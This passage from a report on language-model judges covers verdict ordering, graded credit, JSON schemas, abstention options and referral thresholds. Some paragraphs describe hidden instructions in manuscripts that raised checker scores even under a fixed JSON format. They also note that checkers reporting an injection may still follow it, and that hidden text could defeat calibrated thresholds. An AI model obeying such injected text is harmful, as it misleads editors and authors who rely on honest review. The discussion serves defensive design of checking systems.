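When the verdict came first, the judges marked more criteria as met, both correctly and incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken reasoning can lead it to a mistaken verdict. The better match between verdict and reason is less impressive, because a model that has already given its verdict can write a reason to support it. An editor should not treat a reason written afterwards as a record of how the checker reached its decision.

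A reason written after the verdict cannot affect it, so any difference between verdicts given alone and verdicts followed by a reason must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. These could also explain some of the difference between asking for the verdict first and asking for the reason first.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a result that seems to favour giving reasons before the verdict. Its judges normally explained themselves first, and their consistency fell widely when the researchers told them to give only the verdict. But one of the measures was whether the answer with the higher score also won a direct comparison, whereas Zhang and colleagues repeated an identical question. A judge can answer the same question consistently and still contradict itself when the question changes. Neither result settles which order is better for the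 strongest models, many of which reason privately before they write either the reasons or the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues also compared true-or-false verdicts with credit from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Graded credit lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B in all four of its settings and raised that of Qwen2.5-3B in three of four. It appeared more stable in seven of the eight settings, but the measure favours it, because a judge that switches between 5 and 6 counts as 90% consistent and one that switches between true and false counts as 0% consistent. Graded credit produced fewer ties, and models trained with it as a reward did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. For a checker that must pass or fail a document, the evidence gives little reason to prefer graded credit.

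### JSON and what a schema protects

Developers often ask for the verdict in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested whether 37 older models could supply it. Nearly all models with at least 1.5 billion parameters included valid JSON in their replies, but only a few consistently returned JSON and nothing else. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket or added spaces inside a label. Models were also inconsistent in following an instruction to put the verdict at the end. The test used only 15 items, so it can reveal only frequent faults.

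Software that searches a reply for JSON will handle most such faults. Many services can also enforce a schema, which specifies the permitted fields and values, by blocking any token that would break it. Enforcing fields almost eliminated unreadable replies in Ayyagari's pilot. It probably reduces accuracy only slightly for simple verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier work in which format constraints tended to harm open-ended reasoning but left classification unaffected or improved it. The order of the fields still matters, because a schema that lists the verdict first makes the model give its verdict before it writes an explanation.

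A schema limits what an injected instruction can make a checker write. If the only permitted replies are "accept" and "reject", hidden text cannot make the checker insert a link, write a command for another program or return a page of praise. But a dishonest author wants "accept", and the software will allow it because it checks only the form of the reply, not why the model chose it. In the twelve-model experiment on conference papers, hidden instructions raised scores even though every reply had to follow a fixed JSON format.

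If the checker has a free-text field for reasons, wording from the injected text can end up there and influence an editor or a second model that reads it. Removing the field prevents this but leaves the checker nowhere to report suspicious text. A separate field for quoting such text would help, provided that software then sends the document to a person or removes the passage and runs the check again. This step is needed because models that report an injection may still follow it.

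Enforcing a schema can also hide a model's refusals. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing to review a manuscript, a 6% chance of accepting it and a 4% chance of rejecting it. If the schema permits only "accept" and "reject", the most probable reply is "accept", and the record looks like any other acceptance. A strict two-value schema would have turned Claude Opus 4's 19 refusals in the trial on medical manuscripts into verdicts.

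### Judges that could decline but did not

A third option, such as "cannot tell", lets the checker express doubt, and the theory of response sets gives a statistical reason for including one. But the checker also has to use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether judges do so in fact-checking, where they could find that the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The judges received evidence that people had selected, so a failed search could not explain their errors.

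Four individual judges chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21.3% to 48.0% of 150 claims labelled "conflicting". Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate and gpt-oss-120b the highest, with GPT-5.6 Terra at 29.3%. A panel of three older models had a rate of 18.7%. These errors occurred even though the prompt described when to use "conflicting", forbade reducing such cases to one side, and gave three examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, the rates for the four judges rose to between 59% and 64%.

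Detailed instructions therefore helped considerably. They may also have led judges to label one-sided evidence as conflicting, but the paper contradicts itself on whether this mistake became more or less common.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. A rule that referred only low-confidence verdicts to a person would have missed this case.

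Some careful readers would also answer "refuted". The original annotators agreed substantially overall, but nobody has measured their agreement on the "conflicting" label. Xu started an independent check but did not finish it. Some of the errors may therefore be defensible verdicts.

There is better evidence that judges sometimes ignored a conflict they could recognise. Xu asked them in a new conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two judges said yes for about two thirds of the claims with conflicting evidence that they had decided one way, and for fewer than 12% of the claims they had correctly decided one way. A separate question about conflicting evidence could find many cases that judges miss when they are only given a third verdict option. Asking judges to break down the evidence before giving a verdict in the same reply helped less, and led some to see conflicts that weren't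 there.

### A "none of these" option in legal citations

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked a language-model judge which of several holdings (legal rulings) a court had cited an earlier case for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

Demir compared ordinary language models with decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows seven of the ten models, tested in October 2026.

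| Model | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks but rejected more than a quarter of the correct holdings. Most ordinary models seldom rejected correct holdings but picked wrong ones too often. Demir used the lowest available reasoning setting above none, so these models might do better with more reasoning. Demir and Xu both suggest that models may guess because training and tests usually reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

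When a checker reports probabilities, a user can choose how readily it abstains. pplx-decider chose "none" for 43.5% of the items without a correct holding. Lowering the probability of "none" required to abstain would raise this to 57.7%, but it would also raise false abstentions from 1.8% to 4.2%.

### Errors avoided and cases referred

A checking system can also refer a case to a person whenever two models disagree. Demir tested this on 3,720 items, accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one. The figures are per 1,000 items.

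| Method | Wrong citations | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 184 | 30 |
| Gemini, when pplx-decider agrees | 94 | 127 |

The second model prevented 90 wrong citations at the price of 97 more unnecessary referrals. If a wrong citation costs *k* times as much as an unnecessary referral, the total costs are

Gemini alone: 184*k* + 30

With the second model: 94*k* + 127

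The two are equal when *k* is about 1.1, so the second model is worthwhile if a wrong citation is slightly worse than an unnecessary referral. When Demir assumed a wrong citation was ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the best method for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person and left about 2% or fewer with a wrong citation.

The table understates the true workload because it leaves out justified referrals. The calculation also depends on how often the correct answer is missing. It was missing in 31% of Demir's items, and a journal whose documents seldom lack a clear answer would benefit less from the same rule.

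*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to set the referral threshold in advance. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 5%. The system measures the judge's uncertainty on documents with human labels and finds a threshold below which, with high confidence, no more than 5% of verdicts are wrong. If the judge's uncertainty on a new case is above the threshold, it searches the web, and if its uncertainty is still too high, it abstains.

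The guarantee covers only the verdicts the judge gives. If the judge gives verdicts on 600 of 1,000 documents, about 30 of them may be wrong, and people have to decide the other 400. An unreliable judge could meet the same 5% limit by abstaining on nearly everything. The calibration also holds only for new documents that resemble the labelled ones. A manuscript with hidden text may not resemble them, and such text could defeat this threshold as it could defeat Ba and colleagues' risk score.

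Neither study had people decide the referred cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* excludes them, and Demir's calculation accounts for a person's time but assumes that the person makes no mistakes. That assumption is plausible for a citation someone can look up, but not for a manuscript on which careful editors disagree.
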